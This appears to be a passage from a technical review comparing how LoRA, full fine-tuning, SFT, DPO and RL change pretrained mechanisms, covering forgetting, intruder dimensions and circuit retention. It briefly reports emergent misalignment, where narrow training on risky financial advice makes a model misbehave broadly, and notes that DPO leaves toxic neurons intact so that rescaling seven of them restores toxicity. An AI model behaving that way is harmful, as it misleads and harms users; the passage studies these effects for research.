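where $A_0$, $A_d$ and $A_{\text{full}}$ are the accuracies before training, after training in $d$ dimensions and after full fine-tuning. They would also need to train randomly initialised networks of the same shape on both tasks, to allow for one task simply being harder. Finally, they would have to check the attention patterns after training, since a model confined to a subspace may solve the task differently from one trained in full. If counting b's took as few dimensions as changing the rank, a low dimension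 would say nothing about reuse.

The closest existing result is on tasks with several steps in a fixed order. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), LoRA scored only about half as well as full fine-tuning on these tasks, and raising the rank from 16 to 128 did not help. But even the smallest adapter had 13 million parameters, so this was hardly a test of low dimension. The largest adapter did worst, although it could represent any update a smaller one could, which suggests a problem with the training rather than a lack of capacity. It also isn't known whether the tasks required a new mechanism, because nobody examined the fully fine-tuned model's circuits.

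## Low-rank updates compared with full fine-tuning

In practice, the small update people use most is LoRA. Beside each frozen weight matrix $W$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The model then computes with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA .$$

The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so at first $W' = W$.

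A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ entries, or 0.39% as many. The update can still change all 16.8 million entries, but only by adding a sum of eight rank-one matrices.

Two related methods also train only part of a model. "Adapters" originally meant small trained modules inserted between frozen layers, although many people now call LoRA's $A$ and $B$ an adapter too. Partial freezing trains some weights normally and leaves the rest unchanged. Ahuja and Blevins, for example, froze six middle layers of Gemma.

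### What the rank does not limit

A low-rank update does not have to reuse the pretrained mechanism. Low rank, like low intrinsic dimension, limits neither the size of the update nor its effect on a circuit. For example, multiplying $B$ by 100 makes the update 100 times larger without changing its rank.

A rank-one update can also redirect a circuit. Suppose that a matrix in a letter-counting model turns the direction $v_a$, which represents the letter a, into a signal $u$ of strength $\sigma$, and ignores the direction $v_b$ for the letter b, which is at right angles to $v_a$. The update

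$$\sigma\,u\,(v_b - v_a)^\top$$

has rank one. After it, the matrix turns $v_b$ into the signal and $v_a$ into nothing. The later layers now count b's, and the model can no longer count a's this way.

Some researchers use very large scaling factors with very low ranks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, here risky financial advice, makes it behave badly more generally. One of its settings is a single rank-one adapter with $\alpha = 256$, which multiplies $BA$ by 256 in the formula above. Another uses rank 32 with $\alpha = 64$ across many matrices, which multiplies $BA$ by 2. The rank-one setting shows how strong such an update can be, but the paper questions how robust emergent misalignment is, so this isn't evidence that the update reliably changes a model's character.

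In trained models, an adapter's rank may have little effect on how far it moves the activations. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, K (2026) trained four adapters on Gemma-2-9B with ranks from 4 to 32, raising $\alpha$ in proportion to rank. The average change in the activations at layer 38 of 42 was 321, 345, 321 and 331, although the largest adapter had eight times as many parameters as the smallest. The learning rate can matter much more. *Why Attend to Everything?* (2026) reports that a rank-4 adapter did far more damage to a model's other abilities when its learning rate was ten times higher.

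A fair comparison of low-rank updates with full fine-tuning has to match how well the two models learned the new task and, ideally, how far their weights moved. Using the same learning rate for both does not ensure this, because a step of a given length in $A$ and $B$ changes $W'$ by a different amount than a step of the same length in $W$.

### Code and mathematics in Llama-2-7B

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, applied to all the attention and MLP matrices. They compared the methods on both code and mathematics, in continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and in instruction tuning on about 73 million tokens of code questions or 103 million of mathematics questions. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each method.

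The table gives accuracy in percent. The target score is the best each method reached on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, or on GSM8K. The general score averages three tests of common sense and science, mostly taken after the longest runs. A lower general score means the model forgot more. LoRA's results are for rank 256 unless marked.

| Training data | Target, full | Target, LoRA | General, full | General, LoRA |
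|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

Some of LoRA's advantage comes from learning less. The rank-64 model that kept 50.9% general accuracy scored only 41.7% on HumanEval after four passes through the data. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that a model that changes less will trivially forget less, so they also compared forgetting at equal target scores.

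When trained on code instructions, the rank-256 model learned as much as the fully tuned model and forgot less. Fully tuned models trained with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, also learned about as much as the rank-256 model but forgot more. On mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. On raw mathematics text, the two methods were similar at first, but full fine-tuning later scored higher on GSM8K without forgetting more.

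Biderman and colleagues also measured the rank of the change that full fine-tuning makes. Capturing 90% of the variance in that change took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA, even at the earliest checkpoint. The task may not have needed that many directions, because they note that a low-rank solution may exist that full fine-tuning doesn't usually find, and that adding small random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spectrum. Some of the high rank may therefore come from the kind of accumulated noise that Luo and colleagues blamed for representational drift in their grammar models.

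### New dominant directions

Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top ,$$

where each piece reads one input direction $v_i$ and writes one output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. This is the singular value decomposition, $\sigma_i$ is a singular value, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are singular vectors. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these pieces before and after training. They call a singular vector $y_j$ of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

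$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon ,$$

where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. An intruder can still be a mixture of pretrained directions, since in 4,096 dimensions a vector spread evenly over all of them has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. It is new in the sense that no single pretrained direction resembles it.

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks and also examined the Llama-2 models that Biderman and colleagues had released. They found many intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix in LoRA models, and almost none in fully tuned ones. Llama models had intruders at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 model trained on mathematics did not. In RoBERTa, LoRA's accuracy was within about a point of full fine-tuning on four tasks and up to nearly four points lower on the two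 commonsense tasks, so most of these comparisons are between models with reasonably similar accuracy.

LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, measured by how well RoBERTa still predicted its pretraining text. But on one task, raising the learning rate of a rank-8 adapter increased both the number of intruders and the forgetting, which eventually exceeded that of the fully tuned model. Test accuracy was similar at every rate. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971 in these runs and 0.59 in the Llama models. Using $\alpha = 8$ instead of $\alpha = 2r$ also increased intruders and forgetting while leaving accuracy about the same.

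A higher learning rate makes the whole update larger, which could cause both the intruders and the forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore intervened on the trained weights, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to a fraction $\lambda$ of its strength. The table gives the percentage change in task accuracy and in forgetting:

| Model and training task | Rank | $\lambda$ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
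|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, same question? (QQP) | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −33.2 |
| RoBERTa, does one sentence follow? (MNLI) | 8 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −14.5 |
| RoBERTa, checking facts (FEVER) | 8 | 0.7 | +1.3 | −9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.5 | +1.8 | −25.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 256 | 0.5 | −1.3 | −10.2 |

The intruders therefore cause some of the forgetting and are partly unnecessary for the task, but they don't account for most of the forgetting, at least individually. Even at $\lambda = 0.1$, forgetting in the RoBERTa models fell by only 10 to 52%. Scaling down pretrained directions of similar strength increased forgetting, but this is a weak control because it damages the original model, whereas scaling down an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning. A better control would scale down other parts of the update by the same amount.

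### The same size in one direction or in many

An update's size is usually measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. If a rank-one update and an update spread evenly over 4,096 directions have the same norm, each direction of the spread-out update is $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$ times weaker than the single direction of the rank-one update. The rank-one update can therefore stand out from the pretrained matrix's existing directions when the spread-out update does not.

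Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated how strong the update must be before an intruder appears. If $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the strength of the leading direction of $BA$ and the trained update is multiplied by a number $s$, the intruder should appear at

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{(\alpha/r)\,\sigma_1(BA)} .$$

The threshold $\bar\theta$ depends only on the pretrained matrix. For a square matrix with $p$ singular values it is

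$$\bar\theta = \left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{z_0}{z_0^2-\sigma_i^2}\right)^{-1},$$

where $z_0$ is slightly larger than the largest singular value. If nearly all the others are much smaller, the sum is close to $p/z_0$, so the update has to be about as strong as the matrix's strongest direction. If many values lie near the top, a weaker update is enough. The formula assumes that the update points in directions unrelated to the pretrained ones.

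Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters in seven models. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of cases. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for every layer did equally well, but it requires measuring the thresholds first and can't distinguish between layers. Using the largest singular value as the threshold was within a factor of two less often (71%) but ranked the layers slightly better than the formula did. These results support the general idea of a threshold more than this version of the formula.

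Rank alone did not determine whether intruders appeared. After the same 1,000 steps on mathematics questions, a rank-256 adapter produced intruders in 91% of the matrices tested in Mistral-7B and in none of those tested in OLMo-2-7B. Doubling the Mistral update raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 9.7 to 9,092. Full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold in every layer.

Xie and Alanwar also report that, in interventions of equal norm, layers predicted to be above the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as those below it. This result addresses the weakness in Shuttleworth and colleagues' control and suggests that concentrating an update can do harm that its size doesn't explain. The idea that damage sets in abruptly also has some theoretical support. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and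 Boussard (2024) found a sharp transition to forgetting in a simplified attention model as the norm of the low-rank change grew.

### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, examines when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 on Tulu3, an instruction dataset, and OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset, searching for the best learning rate in every condition. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Low-rank adapters eventually fell behind, and the higher their rank, the later this happened.

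LoRA matched full fine-tuning under two main conditions. First, the adapter needed enough capacity for the data. Thinking Machines estimates that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter and that memorising text takes at most about 1 bit per token. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter has 0.7 billion parameters, so it could store about 1.4 billion bits. Biderman and colleagues' continued pretraining used 20 billion tokens, which could take up to about 20 billion bits to memorise, while their mathematics instructions had only 103 million tokens. The estimate therefore fits their results, which showed a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the first case and almost none in the second. It's a rough guide, because the full model couldn't store 20 billion bits at that rate either.

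Second, the adapter had to cover the MLP matrices. Attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only LoRA at rank 128, though both had about 250 million parameters. This is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that training only the attention layers taught a model the question format but hardly any new facts. LoRA on attention alone may leave stored knowledge intact mainly because it can't change the MLP weights, where the model stores that knowledge.

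Schulman and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning and hardly depended on the rank. They can't explain the factor of ten. Their theoretical estimate, the model's hidden size divided by $2\alpha$, gives 64 for a hidden size of 4,096 and their $\alpha$ of 32. With large batches, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at any rank. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-one LoRA reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning.

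The close agreement early in training has a simple explanation. Because $B$ starts at zero, only $B$ receives a gradient at the first step. If $G$ and $G'$ are the gradients of two examples with respect to $W$, their gradients with respect to $B$ are $\frac{\alpha}{r}GA^\top$ and $\frac{\alpha}{r}G'A^\top$. The entries of $A$ are random with some variance $s_A^2$, so averaged over $A$ the similarity of the two is

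$$\frac{\alpha^2}{r^2}\,\langle GA^\top, G'A^\top\rangle \approx \frac{\alpha^2 s_A^2}{r}\,\langle G, G'\rangle .$$

Apart from a constant, this is the same similarity that governs full fine-tuning in the lazy regime. Training on an example therefore affects other inputs in the same pattern under both methods, provided LoRA covers the matrices that contribute most of the gradient. If fine-tuning stays lazy, both methods rely on the same pretrained features. The argument doesn't apply once those features begin to change.

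All of these experiments measured loss or reward. Two models with equal loss can still work differently inside, as Panigrahi and colleagues found when they compared bias-only training with full fine-tuning.

### Forgetting when the runs are matched, and when they are not

LoRA can look more protective than it is when comparisons don't match how well each method learned the new task. In the Indonesian sentiment experiments, LoRA kept almost all of the old accuracy but barely learned the new languages. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several tasks in turn and found average forgetting of 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. However, the fully tuned model ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%.

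Shuttleworth and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the LoRA update into the weights after each one. LoRA and full fine-tuning started with equal accuracy on the first task, but LoRA's fell much faster during training on the later tasks, especially at low ranks. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. However, they kept the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate fixed and set $\alpha = 2r$, so the learning rate was 64 times higher at rank 1 than at rank 64, which may partly explain the worse results at low ranks.

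Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning always forgets less. In one comparison in *Least but not Last* (2026), both reached 92.9% accuracy, but LoRA had the higher forgetting score (6.6 compared with 5.3). In another, LoRA was more accurate (90.1% compared with 87.6%) and forgot less (0.4 compared with 2.7). Matching accuracy does not control for the size of the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning runs, LoRA moved the weights about seven times less than full fine-tuning did. LoRA also left the embedding and output layers unchanged, while full fine-tuning changed both. Any difference between those models could come from the low rank, the smaller movement or the untouched layers.

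### Circuits and features after each kind of update

Prakash and colleagues provide a rare comparison of one circuit after both kinds of update, using models fine-tuned on arithmetic. Llama-7B's original circuit for tracking which box holds an object worked about equally well in Goat, trained with LoRA, and in FLoat, trained in full, so the kind of update made almost no difference to whether the circuit survived. But neither model was fine-tuned on the box task, so training may have had little tendency to change that circuit with either method.

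*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) compares internal features in deep networks that learn several tasks in turn. When both methods had learned the new task equally well, full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA and changed the old task's features more. The change was measured by centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of activations match apart from rotation and overall scale. This is good evidence that a low-rank update can protect old representations without learning the new task less well. However, the share of LoRA's update that fell on the channels important for the first task was no smaller than chance at any rank. LoRA's updates therefore did not avoid the old mechanism, and may have preserved it by changing it less.

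The evidence from sparse autoencoders is less clear. K trained new autoencoders on the difference between each adapted Gemma model's activations and the base model's, then compared their features with the base model's dictionary. The cosine between each new feature and its closest match averaged only 0.071, which K takes as evidence that LoRA creates structure largely separate from the base model's features. K uses a random baseline of about zero, but the closest of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have an average cosine of about 0.067. The new features therefore resemble the old ones barely more than random directions do, and autoencoder features that never trained properly would score about the same. K also had no fully tuned model for comparison, so the result can't be attributed to low rank.

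Parts of the same low-rank adapter can relate differently to the pretrained weights. In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), the most useful parameters fell into two groups. Those in attention matrices that read from the residual stream aligned with the strongest directions of the pretrained weights, which is consistent with the adapter strengthening existing mechanisms. Those in matrices that write to the stream produced updates concentrated in a few directions, which can become intruder dimensions if the updates are strong enough.

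## Supervised, preference and reinforcement training

Most of the experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but developers also use direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL). Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, describe all of these with one formula from earlier work. If $o$ is an answer to a prompt $q$, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the current model's probabilities, training moves the weights along

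$$\sum_t c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}).$$

The methods differ in who writes the answer and in the coefficient $c_t$ on each of its tokens.

In SFT, the answers come from a fixed dataset and every coefficient is 1. DPO also uses a fixed dataset, in which each prompt has a better answer $y_+$ and a worse one $y_-$. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant, and

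$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}$$

measures how much more the current model favours the better answer than the frozen starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ did. Differentiating gives a coefficient of $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ for the tokens of the better answer and minus that for the worse one. The coefficients start at $\pm\beta/2$ and shrink towards zero as the preference grows.

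In RL, the model writes the answers itself. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and sets each answer's coefficient to its reward minus the group's average, rescaled. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the coefficients are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Researchers expect RL to stay closer to existing mechanisms than SFT does because RL trains on answers the model samples itself. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.001, an SFT example containing that token pushes its score up at nearly full strength on every pass. In RL, a group of eight sampled answers has less than a 1% chance of containing the token at that point, so training mostly selects among things the model already does. This limit weakens over a long run because the sampled answers change along with the model. The limit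 is mainly due to the source of the training text. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and no average subtracted, RL's update is the same as that of SFT on the model's own correct answers.

### Circuit retention after SFT and RL

Rojas Nunez and colleagues tested the expectation on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They found each circuit by learning a mask that selects attention heads and replaces their activations with those from an altered prompt, such as one with a different answer key or molecule. The mask is trained to change the model's answer while replacing as few heads as possible. About 52% of the original circuit's 297 heads were also in the circuit after SFT, and about 68% after RL.

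Since each circuit covers about half the model, much of this overlap would occur by chance:

| | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the new circuit | 265 | 296 |
| Original heads expected by chance | 137 | 153 |
| Original heads found | about 154 | about 202 |
| Position between chance (0%) and the most possible (100%) | 14% | 34% |

The difference between SFT and RL is too large to result from drawing heads at random. However, the researchers do not report how closely two searches of the same unchanged model would agree, so even the RL figure could be close to the highest agreement this method would find.

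SFT and RL also started from different models, because RL continued from the SFT model. If the SFT model had kept 52% of the circuit, RL must have brought back about 48 of the original heads. The paper also reports training trajectories that start from 100% retention, in which SFT fell to 63.5% after one epoch and 59.0% after two, while RL fell to 69.8% and then rose to 72.5%. It does not reconcile these figures with the 52% and 68%, or give the circuit sizes needed to calculate the retention expected by chance in these trajectories.

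At low scores on the new task, SFT and RL kept similar shares of the circuit. The gap grew as scores rose, and in the highest-scoring group RL kept 15.8 percentage points more. This suggests that SFT's extra disruption is not only due to learning more. However, the highest group includes every score above 65%, and SFT learned the task faster, so its scores within that group may have been higher.

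The RL model's predictions had moved further from the original model's than the SFT model's had, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This does not fit the usual explanation that RL should preserve mechanisms because it keeps the model's outputs close to those of the starting model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that closeness in outputs may be a poor guide to what happens inside the model. They also found almost no relation between how much a head mattered in the original model and how much its mask value changed (correlations of −0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for RL), which could mean that much of the turnover was among heads the model could do without. The study covers only attention heads in one model on one task, and the paper does not give the learning rates.

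### A toxic capability that DPO leaves in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines how DPO affects a capability it is meant to suppress. The researchers studied GPT-2 Medium, which readily produces insults and swear words. Each neuron in an MLP block has a key vector, which determines when the neuron switches on, and a value vector, which it then adds to the residual stream. The researchers used a linear probe trained to recognise toxic comments to find neurons whose value vectors promote toxic words.

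Training the model on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. But every set of weights still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic value vectors had hardly changed. Their neurons activated less because the residual stream had shifted away from the directions that activate them.

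The shift came from small changes to many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative output instead of zero, so it still subtracts a little of its value vector, and thousands of these small contributions add up to an offset. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the score returned to 0.458. The same change would presumably make the original model more toxic too, so the result shows that the toxic neurons still work but doesn't show that DPO learned only the offset.

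As with a wrapper, the old capability remains, but the change is spread across layers, whereas Jain and colleagues could remove their wrappers by deleting a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, which is common in preference training and usually absent from SFT. The DPO loss has no explicit KL penalty. It depends only on $m$, so the probabilities of both answers could move far from their starting values without changing the loss, as long as they moved together. Stopping early could also explain the small changes. Without a supervised run on the same data, we can't conclude from this experiment that the objective caused the difference.

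### SFT and RL from one base model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, did start SFT and RL from the same model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT versions learned from worked solutions by a larger model, keeping only those with correct final answers. The RL versions used GRPO and were rewarded only for the final answer. These are the accuracies in percent:

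| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | Qwen3-4B | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |

To compare the models' features, they trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for the activations of two models. Every feature has a separate output vector for each model, $W^{(O)}$ for the original and $W^{(T)}$ for the tuned one, and the ratio

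$$\frac{\lVert W^{(T)}\rVert_1}{\lVert W^{(O)}\rVert_1 + \lVert W^{(T)}\rVert_1}$$

is near 0.5 for a shared feature, near 1 for one that exists only in the tuned model and near 0 for one that the tuned model has lost. Most features were shared after both kinds of training. SFT also produced many features with ratios above 0.8 and a noticeable number near 0, and RL produced few of either. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

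The features that SFT added appeared early and stayed, while the most distinctive features of the RL model kept changing until late in training. The RL result is harder to interpret because, if RL adds few new features, its "top 50" most distinctive ones may be largely shared features with small, noisy differences. Those would reshuffle between checkpoints even if nothing important was changing.

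Shi and colleagues then identified 50 features in one model and 16 in the other that were more active in the RL model than in the base model on questions that only the RL model answered correctly. Amplifying these features in the base model corrected 12.5 to 55.6% of those questions, and they conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it. Testing only questions the base model got wrong favours finding a gain, because changing its answers cannot lower its score. If amplification simply made the model guess among four options, it would get about a quarter of them right. The larger gains exceed that, but Shi and colleagues did not compare them with the effect of amplifying random features.

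The training method may not fully explain the contrast between SFT and RL, although the paper attributes it to the method alone because the base model and the problems were the same. The learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT ($5\times10^{-5}$) than for RL ($10^{-6}$). Both made one pass through the problems in batches of 128. Even if RL split the 1,024 answers from each batch into 16 updates, the product of learning rate and steps would be about three times larger for SFT. The SFT models were also trained on text written by another model, which may account for many of the features they added.

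### Stronger edges after RL

Zhang and colleagues compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after RL or DPO, using edge attribution scores on mathematics problems that both versions answered correctly. On the longest excerpts from school-level word problems, the average size of an edge's score rose by 13% after GRPO in DeepSeek-Math and by 20% in a Mistral model trained with proximal policy optimisation, an older RL algorithm, but fell by 1% in a Qwen model trained with DPO. The scores were also spread more evenly over the edges after RL. They take these results as evidence that RL engages dormant pathways, which they attribute to sampling exposing the model to more varied solutions than a fixed dataset does.

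That would be a form of reuse, but the evidence is indirect. An edge's score is an activation multiplied by a gradient, so it can grow because the output has become more sensitive to that edge, even if the model uses no new pathway. All four models had already been through SFT, so the study measures what RL or DPO adds to SFT, not how either differs from it. The contrast with DPO is based on one pair of models.

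Zhang and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature within RL. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.6 raised accuracy to 51.2%, while a temperature of 1.0, which makes the answers more random, left it at about 36.5%. The average edge score also rose less at the higher temperature. They interpret this as showing that the internal changes cause the improvement, but temperature could have affected accuracy and edge scores separately. The test does show that one RL algorithm can have quite different internal effects depending on a single setting.

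### Following the prompt over memory

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, put all three kinds of training in one experiment. They studied context grounding, which means answering from the prompt when it contradicts what the model remembers. Starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they trained nine versions, five with GRPO, three with SFT and one with DPO. Before and after training, they knocked out every attention head in turn and listed the eight with the largest effect. The table shows how often some of the versions followed the prompt over memory, as a share of the cases where they gave one of the two answers:

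| Training | Followed the prompt | Top heads shared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | – |
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | 0.569 | 8 of 8 |
| SFT without conflicts | 0.583 | 7 of 8 |
| SFT mostly on conflicts | 0.620 | 7 of 8 |
| DPO | 0.646 | 7 of 8 |

Two random sets of eight from the model's 336 heads would share 0.2 heads on average, and the top eight heads for recalling facts from memory shared none with the grounding heads. Unlike the circuits of Rojas Nunez and colleagues, these sets are small enough that a large overlap is unlikely to arise by chance. DPO changed the behaviour far more on questions like those it had trained on, from 0.586 to 0.964, but the model still used nearly the same heads.

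Gupta and Gupta also estimated a direction in the starting model's activations that separates following the prompt from following memory. Adding it to the starting model produced 35% of DPO's improvement without any training. They then subtracted it from the trained models. With a random direction of the same size subtracted instead, the models followed the prompt at a rate of 0.70 after DPO and 0.67 after SFT on conflicts. Subtracting the estimated direction lowered these rates to 0.43 and 0.27. These rates cover all the tested questions, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. The starting model's rate was about 0.46, so the subtraction removed more than training had added. The trained models evidently still depend on this direction, but that doesn't prove that training improved them by strengthening it. The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the heads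 may not date from pretraining.

The GRPO results show how the objective can limit what a model learns. GRPO raised the score it was rewarded for, the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, from 0.442 to 0.563, but hardly affected grounding. For 61% of the training prompts, the sampled answers differed too little in reward to give a useful signal. A short supervised warm-up made the right kind of answer more common in the samples, but the share of prompts without a useful signal stayed at about 62%, and GRPO then added almost nothing. However, Gupta and Gupta say that objective, data and training budget vary together in their comparison. GRPO ran for only 200 steps at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, and DPO ran for 800 steps on different data.

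### The objective or its settings

Differences in learning rate alone could produce much of the contrast between SFT and RL, since Rofin and colleagues found that higher rates caused more forgetting even within SFT. Update size also varies within RL. The RL stage that strengthened cue-following in smaller models barely changed the weights or cue-following of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) found that a measure of activation geometry stayed at the base model's level after a light GRPO run but had shifted in the heavily tuned chat version of Gemma-2-2B. The paper does not attribute the difference to the amount of training, because the models come from different families and the chat model was tested on text without its chat format.

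A difference in accuracy is a less likely explanation for the results of Shi and colleagues, since their RL models learned mathematics at least as well as the SFT models while adding fewer features. But accuracy may overstate what the models had to learn. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a GRPO run raised accuracy on MATH500 by 13 points under strict marking, which requires the expected answer format, but by only 3 under lenient marking. Learning mainly to format answers correctly requires little change in how a model reasons.

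The objective itself affects which behaviours training can reach, because RL can't reinforce an answer the model never samples. This evidence doesn't settle whether RL preserves mechanisms better than SFT at the same learning rate, update size and accuracy. One could test this by training copies of one model with RL, with SFT on another model's solutions, and with SFT on the model's own correct answers, then comparing their circuits at equal accuracy and again at equal distance from the starting weights. If SFT on the model's own answers kept as much of the circuit as RL did, the source of the text would explain RL's advantage. If SFT on the other model's solutions also kept as much, the advantage would probably come from the learning rate and the size of the update.

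## Predicting the outcome before training

Researchers learn what fine-tuning did to a mechanism by comparing the model before and after the run. A forecaster has only the base model, the fine-tuning data and the recipe, meaning the learning rate, number of steps, form of the update and training objective. From these, the forecaster states the probabilities that the model will reuse the old mechanism, wrap it or replace it. After the run, researchers can probe the model, run its old circuit alone and retrain it on the old task to see which outcome occurred. They can then grade the forecast with the Brier score,

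$$\sum_{o}(p_o-y_o)^2 ,$$

where $p_o$ is the probability given to outcome $o$, and $y_o$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A forecast of 75% reuse, 20% wrapping and 5% replacement scores 0.11 if the model reuses the mechanism and 1.21 if it wraps it. Giving each outcome one third scores 0.67 whatever happens.

A literature search found no study that predicts, before training, whether fine-tuning will reuse or replace a mechanism and then checks the prediction. Existing studies predict a model's performance, its behaviour or the importance of its components.

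### Forecasting performance and behaviour

A correct forecast of a model's accuracy may not show which mechanism the model uses. For example, on strings with the planted shortcut, the letter-counting wrappers gave the same correct answers that real counting would.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of 682 real training runs. The forecaster is given the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, a description and some of the code, and predicts the rest of the curve. A score of 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 means it is perfect. On loss curves, the best language model (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13. No method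 reliably identified runs that would later fail.

Including related runs in the prompt cut the error in predicting loss curves by 39%. Someone predicting mechanisms can't do the same, because there seems to be no collection of runs labelled as reuse, wrapping or replacement.

The benefit of a pilot run, a short trial before the full one, depends on the task. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, split the error of the best possible forecast after a pilot of $c$ steps into two parts,

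$$\mathcal{L}(c)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}+\mathcal{V}(c),\qquad \mathcal{V}(c)\approx b\,c^{-\alpha}.$$

A longer pilot reduces $\mathcal{V}(c)$, but no pilot can reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$. Doubling the pilot's length halves $\mathcal{V}(c)$ if $\alpha$ is 1, but cuts it by only 16% if $\alpha$ is 0.25.

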